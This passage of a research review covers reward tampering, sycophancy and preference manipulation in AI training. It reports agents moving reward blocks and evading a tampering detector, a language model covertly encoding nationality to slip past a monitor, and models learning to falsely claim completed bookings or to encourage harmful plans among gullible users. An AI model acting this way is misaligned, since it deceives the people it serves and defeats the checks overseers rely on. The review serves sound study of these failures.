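The average change is $-0.25$, so the agent learns to press less often. This average would be the same if the button did nothing, because the extra 10 points push $\theta$ down by 5 when the query is about working and up by 5 when it is about pressing, and the two queries are equally likely after a press.

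The cancellation doesn't depend on the even split. Let $c(s')$ be the amount that the resulting state $s'$ adds to the rating. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c(s'))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(s')]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

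The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. Its second factor is

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

so the corruption drops out of the average.

The button still affects individual updates. In the table, the useful signal is 0.25 per step, while the button causes swings of 5 in either direction, so the agent needs many ratings before the signal outweighs the noise. That matters when the ratings come from people, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms use a lot of data.

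Drawing the two actions independently is not always enough. Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, in which the policy shifts during training. In periods when the agent often presses the button, it also often asks about pressing, so the ratings for pressing come disproportionately from steps where the button has inflated them. The correction gives more weight to ratings of actions that the agent rarely asks about. In 100 runs of the two-action example, the corrected version favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15, and a version that asked about the actions it took did so in none.

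### What the cancellation requires

The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption fails in many real settings because of *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the ratings people give when the agent asks about those same actions. An example would be a sales pitch that convinces people that sales pitches are helpful.

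Suppose the button adds 10 only to queries about pressing, and the agent presses with probability $p$. A query about pressing then gets $10p$ on average and a query about working gets 1, so the expected update favours pressing whenever $p$ is above 0.1. An agent that starts by pressing 20% of the time will tend to press more often, while one that starts at 5% will tend to stop. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still avoid tampering if such actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave a proof to later work.

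They also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate. The supervisor has to know the long-term consequences of an action that the agent may never take, which is harder than rating something that has just happened. If the supervisor sincerely approves of a harmful action, a decoupled agent will learn to take it.

Even where both assumptions hold at each step, decoupled approval does not make learning uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Suppose the household robot tidies every day for a month, and its owner gets used to a tidy house and starts to rate tidying more highly. The robot then learns to tidy, whereas a month of cooking might have taught it to cook. Because of decoupling, no update rewarded the robot for changing her mind, so it had no motive to do so, but what it learnt still depended on what it did.

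### Rewards stored in blocks

In most simulated training, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect, so tampering is impossible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulation without such a channel. The simulation stores feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so an agent that moves the blocks changes the feedback it reads. The simulation resets one block at every step, so moving that block corrupts a single reading. The other block is the reference point, and moving it corrupts every later reading as well.

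Uesato and colleagues trained several agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor, and taking that apple ended the episode. A neural network already trained on secure rewards stood in for the human supervisor and did not specifically penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the number the agent read was ever off by more than 10.

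| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with the secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate roughly measures how often tampering happens by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered at the same rate.

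Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came without decoupling. The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The approval agents maximised the rating of one action at a time, so they had no reason to seek out a block to raise later ratings. They collected apples until their route happened to take them past a block, then picked it up and carried it around. Decoupling removed much of this tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn that the benefit of maximising one action's rating at a time depends on the task. If one "action" is a broad instruction to another program, a single step may be enough to tamper.

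The detector did badly for a different reason. It had caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learnt to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The results are averages of two training runs that used a simulated supervisor whose approval was close to ideal. They support the claim about motives in a setting that Uesato and colleagues say does not fully satisfy the assumption behind the proof. They provide little evidence about whether people could supply ratings of that quality.

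### Judging a step before its results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the myopia but let the overseer judge the action that the agent actually takes. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects afterwards. A MONA agent in state $s_i$ chooses

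$$\arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like, but must not base the estimate on what the action led to.

If the household robot is an ordinary learner, it credits its question with the reward from the job that follows, so it values the leading question at 9.1 and the neutral one at 5.5. An overseer who understands how leading questions work would rate the leading question 5.1 and the neutral one 5.5 for how well they should serve the owner, so a MONA robot would ask the neutral question. If the overseer instead waited for the job's reward and used it as the rating, the robot would again value the leading question at 9.1.

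MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well through a combination of steps that people would not want, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence. It can work even if the overseer doesn't recognise the plan, as long as they see no good reason for the step that prepares it. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent does have an incentive to control the present approval, for example by making a human rater believe that a bad step will turn out well, so MONA doesn't make the learning uninfluenceable either.

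In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, review invented loan applications in two steps. The model first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, and a second model deducted reward for any mention of it. The first model then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own rewritten version. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. An agent that covertly signaled nationality in the rewritten version could therefore score higher than an honest one.

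Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learnt to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries without setting off the monitor. It described one Welsh teacher's finances favourably, although she earned barely more than she spent. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only "Welsh" to "English", the new summary warned that she had little disposable income. Across the dataset, such changes sharply reduced this agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. They made almost no difference to the score of the MONA agent, which had received the same rewards at each step.

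A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not cause the model to hide its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it *rewarded* mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before this training began.

In another variant, they based approval for the first step on the result when a frozen copy of the model finished the task, instead of on the overseer's foresight. The agent went back to encoding nationality, because the tone of its summaries influenced the frozen copy too. They expect a similar problem if the overseer delegates the judgement to a prediction market, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.

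The drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't see the point of the steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. In the loan experiment, the MONA agent scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, while the ordinary agent scored higher.

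An agent can do better work while earning less of the measured reward. In a programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, each agent wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. The ordinary agent learnt to write correct but trivial tests. The MONA agent scored lower, but its programs did better on held-out tests.

A third experiment varied how far ahead the agent planned. The agent had to push one block into a hole watched by a camera. When the overseer's ratings were very noisy, an agent that planned only one step ahead often failed, and planning somewhat further ahead helped. When the agent planned too far ahead, it blocked the camera's view and collected the reward twice. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA.

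### Training on users' ratings

MONA does not help when a model can win undeserved approval with a single answer. Language models can win it by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Companies have an incentive to train on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up, because the ratings are free and reflect what users like.

A system can get an undeserved high rating in several ways. It may find an answer that the person was already inclined to like. It may change the person's judgement, by giving them a false belief or altering what they want. Or it may alter the scoring system, as the agents in REALab did when they moved the blocks. Only the last two influence the source of the feedback, and they call for different remedies.

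In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training.

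In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated encouragement highly, so the model learnt to encourage them. In another, the model learnt to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Conversations in both settings lasted one reply, and the users already wanted encouragement or agreement before the model replied. The results therefore show that training selected for pleasing answers, not that the model changed what users wanted.

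A third setting comes closer to changing people's judgement. Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learnt to claim it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The false claim raised its rating because users believed it.

In the fourth setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learnt to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. The model therefore influenced a decision that affected a later rating, but Williams and colleagues describe the set-up as unrealistic.

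They divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded encouragement, and everyone else, who did not. The background text portrayed gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Their most striking result was that when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model still learnt to encourage harmful behaviour in that group, while giving the others appropriate advice. The result did not depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

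A calculation with invented numbers shows why even a small group matters. Suppose 98 of 100 users rate sound advice at 0.9 and encouragement at 0.1, while the other two rate sound advice at 0.2 and encouragement at 0.9.

| Behaviour | Total rating from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 88.6 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6 |
| Encouragement for the two, sound advice for the rest | 90.0 |

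Treating the two users differently earns the most, but it raises the total by only 1.4, so a developer who tracked average satisfaction would see hardly any change. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests did not detect this behavior either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original for sycophancy or toxicity.

The experiments tested two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from claiming false bookings to steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

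Separating the feedback from the action would not have solved the therapy case. The gameable users sincerely approved of encouragement, so a decoupled agent that asked them about it would have received the same high ratings. MONA would not have helped if those users had also been the overseers, because a single reply was enough to cause the harm. A better-informed judge could help in the booking case, because anyone who saw the error message would know the claim was false.

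Because the users were simulated, the experiments show what this kind of training can teach a model when some people give such ratings, but not how many real users give them. Williams and colleagues argue that the number need not be large. They also cite a concurrent study of real people by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead its evaluators about factual and programming questions. That is evidence of influence on people's judgement of particular answers, though not on their values.

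No model altered the scoring system in these studies of user ratings. Evidence that models can do so comes mostly from environments built to make it possible, such as REALab and the camera experiment. But *AI Finds A Way* cites a 2024 case in which language models manipulated a labelling system to improve their apparent performance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared in 2025 in ChatGPT, a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

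In a first explanation on 29 April, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, quotes this explanation. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and that this reward weakened the influence of the other reward models.

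According to the report, OpenAI had asked its testers to look at the update's tone and style but had given them no specific instructions about sycophancy. Some of them felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in comparison tests liked it, and the company released the update. Those tests were unlikely to expose the fault because they relied on much the same kind of immediate user reaction that had caused it.

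Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's second account, compares that account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. OpenAI's account is limited as evidence because it is a company's diagnosis after the event, not a controlled comparison of models trained with and without the new reward. It supports the view that optimising for users' reactions can select for pleasing answers in a real product, but it does not show that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted or interfered with the recording of their ratings. A rating given straight after a reply can't reveal a change in what users want, and OpenAI conceded in its first explanation that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

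## People whose preferences change, 2022 to 2026

A rating records what a user wants when she gives it. Most of the designs discussed so far assume that she will keep wanting it, so the agent has a single reward function to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Each instruction correctly states what she wanted at the time.

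The assistant may have helped change Alice's mind. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learnt that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice is now truly satisfied, but the outcome might have horrified her at the start.

### A decision process that includes the person

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. To the states $s$ and actions $a$ of an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a single reward function, a DR-MDP adds the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how she judges events, including her beliefs and moods. Each action may now change both the world and the person, with probability

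$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Any cognitive state can therefore judge any step, even one that happened while the person was in a different state. If no policy is best under every $\theta$ the person could reach, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts.

Influence is defined by comparison with a system that does nothing. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of never acting, and let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

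$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person's preferences. Unlike the definition of incentives in causal influence diagrams, this one includes influence that is only a side effect and doesn't benefit the agent.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the agent can't steer its result, whereas Carroll and colleagues ask whether the agent influences the person. An agent whose goal is whatever Alice wanted on the first day can't change that goal, but it may still change what she wants later.

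### Whose preferences count?

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. In his natural state, Bob assigns 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. After his conversion, he assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown them. Over three steps, the two plans score as follows:

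| Whose judgement counts | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each a different notion of alignment. *Real-time reward* scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks has roughly this objective, and it would convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues object to defending this result on the grounds that Bob's later enjoyment could outweigh his early dislike. They argue that this defense assumes the scores of different selves can be added, and that each self would have a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could protect himself by scoring the conspiracies at −1,000,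 and converted Bob could respond by scoring them at 1,000.

Under *final reward*, the person as they are at the end judges everything that came before. The argument for it is that people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives the agent even more freedom to influence them. The agent can influence Bob in a single step, because once that step has changed him, he scores it at 100. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare finished answers that may already have persuaded them.

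*Initial reward* uses only the preferences the person starts with. It protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Refitting the reward function periodically may not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracies.

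An agent that maximises initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he hates it and scores each further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted to be a poet. It can't alter that original ambition, so learning about it is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. But the assistant still changes what Derek wants and leaves him miserable.

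Two objectives refer to the preferences the person would have had without the system. *Natural shifts reward* uses them to judge each step, so the goal changes as the person would have changed anyway. It doesn't help Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the assistant still makes him a poet. *Constrained real-time reward* scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, but permits only policies under which those preferences change as they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing qualifies.

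*Myopic reward* optimises one step ahead using the person's current preferences. It leaves natural Bob alone, but it keeps a converted Bob converted and still pushes Derek into poetry. With *privileged reward*, the designers pick one cognitive state as the correct judge. That works if they pick well, but they first have to decide whose judgement is correct.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective, *ParetoUD*, as a cautious alternative. A policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the agent picks one that can't be improved for any of these states without being made worse for another. Showing Bob conspiracies doesn't meet it, because natural Bob values that at −300 and doing nothing at 30, so the agent leaves him alone.

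The same caution seems excessive in a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana assigns −100 to a nudge, while energised Diana assigns it 100 and wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Under ParetoUD, the trainer never nudges her. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only these numbers can give both results.

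A possible reply is to include the person's cognitive state in the state of the world and use a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once somebody has assigned a value to every complete history. Armstrong and colleagues' reward functions could do the same because they score complete histories. But somebody must still decide how much to lower a history's score if the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

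### How far ahead the system plans

A system that plans over a short horizon can't carry out influence that takes longer than that horizon. Influence it can carry out may also not have time to increase its total reward. Over two steps, converting Bob yields $-100 + 100 = 0$ in real-time reward and leaving him alone yields 20, so conversion yields more only over three or more steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an agent that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Any reward lost at first only delays the point at which the change yields more in total. For example, if changing someone loses 1,000 points and then brings one extra point a day, the agent recovers the loss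 after 1,000 days.

A longer horizon can also remove an incentive for influence. Clickbait gets a better immediate response than real news, but it leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead shows the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead shows news until the last step, when it has no later rewards to lose. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but they conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive for influence.

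### Measuring the shifts a recommender causes

Natural shifts reward requires an estimate of how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, which nobody can observe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already developed a way to estimate this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network predicts a user's next preferences, and a fixed formula converts these into the probability of choosing each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network's predictions until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, a program simulates the user's choice from a list that the recommender would show, adds that choice to the record and repeats the process.

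A user's "natural" preferences would ideally be those she would have if she could see and digest all the available content. Carroll and colleagues instead use the preferences she would develop with a recommender that shows items at random. Their penalised recommender scores the items a user picks by their value under her present, initial and natural preferences, and maximises the sum of the three scores. An item she likes only because the recommender has changed her preferences therefore scores lower.

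They tested the method on simulated users who tend to adopt whatever preferences seem likely to bring them more enjoyment. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, so a recommender can gain by moving users towards those preferences. The table shows average scores for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
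|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences in one region. What users picked had no value under their initial preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to their initial and natural preferences, but reduced engagement by about 30%.

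A company that trained directly on its users this way would expose them to the manipulation it wants to avoid, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on users simulated by the neural network. Measured by the true preferences, the penalised version had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network ranked them correctly but estimated the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice its real value. A designer might use such a model to compare two recommenders, but should not rely on it to judge whether either is harmless.

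Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the results show that the method can work, but not how much real recommenders change people. The random recommender is also a doubtful stand-in for no recommender. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely.

### Later work on changing preferences

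Users may notice the influence and resist it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models an opinion as a number from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A user starts at $x_0$, and the platform keeps showing her articles with the position $u_0$. If she always clicks, her opinion approaches

$$\eta x_0 + (1-\eta) u_0,$$

where $\eta$ measures the pull of her original view. With $\eta = 0.25$, someone who starts at −1 and sees only articles at 1 ends up at 0.5. If she gradually cuts down her use of the platform, her opinion returns to −1. In this model she can protect herself without the designers' help, but she has to notice the drift and give up much of what the platform offers.

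Other work concerns changes that designers would want a system to follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that a model trained on a single snapshot of people's moral judgements may fail to predict their later decisions, and notes that repeated questioning can reveal how their preferences change. A system should follow a real change of mind, but a person's answers can also change while her values stay the same. She may have answered carelessly, and the system should average out such answers. Or she may still be finding out what she likes, like the film viewer Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, whose choices change while her reward function stays the same.

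*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole societies, whose values change between generations or after sudden shocks. A personalised assistant that aims at the preferences it currently infers from its user does not account for these changes. Its recommendations can also enter later training data, which makes users more alike.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) seeks to extend the DR-MDP approach by treating how people's judgements change during long interaction with a system as part of what alignment should aim at. It points out that alignment remains underdetermined without assumptions about which of a person's changing preferences should count, the same difficulty that Bob and Diana illustrate.

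### Settling the process or keeping it open

If people's preferences change, designers have a reason to let them correct what an agent has learnt. But Armstrong and colleagues argue that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The agent affects what people see, and therefore whether they modify the process.

Suppose the household robot has concluded from a questionnaire that its owner wants tidying, worth 10. If she notices that it misread her answers, she will change its learning rule so that it cooks instead, which is worth 1. She has a 40% chance of noticing if the robot works in front of her, and a 5% chance if it works while she is out. The robot's expected value is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 1 = 6.4$ if it works in front of her and $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 1 = 9.55$ if it works while she is out, so it waits until she leaves.

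Settling everything in advance removes this motive, because the owner can no longer change the rule. But the robot would then misread the questionnaire permanently. Designers would also have to foresee every reward function a person might want before seeing the agent at work.

Direct learning partly solves the problem, because a direct learner treats a correction as evidence about what its owner wanted all along. If its model of her is right, it gains nothing by avoiding her. But this applies only to corrections that the model allows for. The owner with a migraine, for example, would have had to modify the learning process itself to get her robot to keep still. And if she has changed her mind since the morning, her new instruction is not evidence about what she wanted then.

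Keeping the process open also has a weakness, because people can correct an agent only with the judgement they have at the time, which the agent may already have affected. For example, a converted Bob would approve of the recommender if asked to review it.

Armstrong and colleagues end their paper by asking whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify at run time. They do not define the term. Under one possible definition, no choice of policy could shift the expected probability of any reward function by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The household robot could then gain at most $9\varepsilon$ by steering, which is 0.09 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so even a slight inconvenience would outweigh the gain. But if the two jobs differed in value by 1,000 points instead of 9, the robot could gain up to 10 with the same $\varepsilon$.

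This definition would also permit the chess player's swap, which leaves the probability of each reward function unchanged on average. A stricter compromise would limit how much the agent can change its reward function in each possible environment separately. The designers would need a model of what people would have said in each environment under the agent's other policies, as in counterfactual reward learning. They would also have to choose the limit, and one tight enough to stop the robot from hiding might leave the owner little ability to correct the robot.

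### Teaching and manipulating

An agent that isn't allowed to influence people at all can't teach them anything, so many designers will want to allow some kinds of influence and forbid others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. Rational persuasion instead appeals to reasoning and evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes influencing people without their full awareness or understanding from giving them honest arguments that lead them to endorse their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

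Both distinctions concern *how* the influence works. The formal definition of influence in a DR-MDP compares only the resulting cognitive states with those that would have arisen anyway. If Bob drops a false belief because the system showed him good evidence, that counts as influence as much as if the system had deceived him into holding it. Path-specific objectives don't separate the two cases either, since they exclude every effect that passes through the person's opinions, whether an argument or a trick produced it.

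ParetoUD comes closer, because it permits influence that the person would approve of both before and after. It would allow a lesson that a student wants now and will value later. But it would forbid one that she dreads now but will be grateful for later, which has the same structure as Bob's conversion. It can also permit manipulation. The gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments wanted the chatbot to encourage their harmful plans and were pleased when it did. Unless they could reach a cognitive state in which they would object to the encouragement, ParetoUD would permit it.

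Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention that designers could judge each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. An assistant would then gain nothing by falsely claiming to have booked a ticket, since a user who knew the truth would give it a low rating. This separates informing from deceiving, at least where somebody can establish the facts. It doesn't help when a system changes someone's values without telling her anything false, for example by showing her only true stories that make her angry.

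They also suggest letting people's reward functions score changes from one cognitive state to another. Bob might then accept a change of mind caused by argument but reject one caused by repetition. The system would need to recognise the difference, and Bob's standards could themselves change. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a system that changes its users' idea of manipulation until they regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion.
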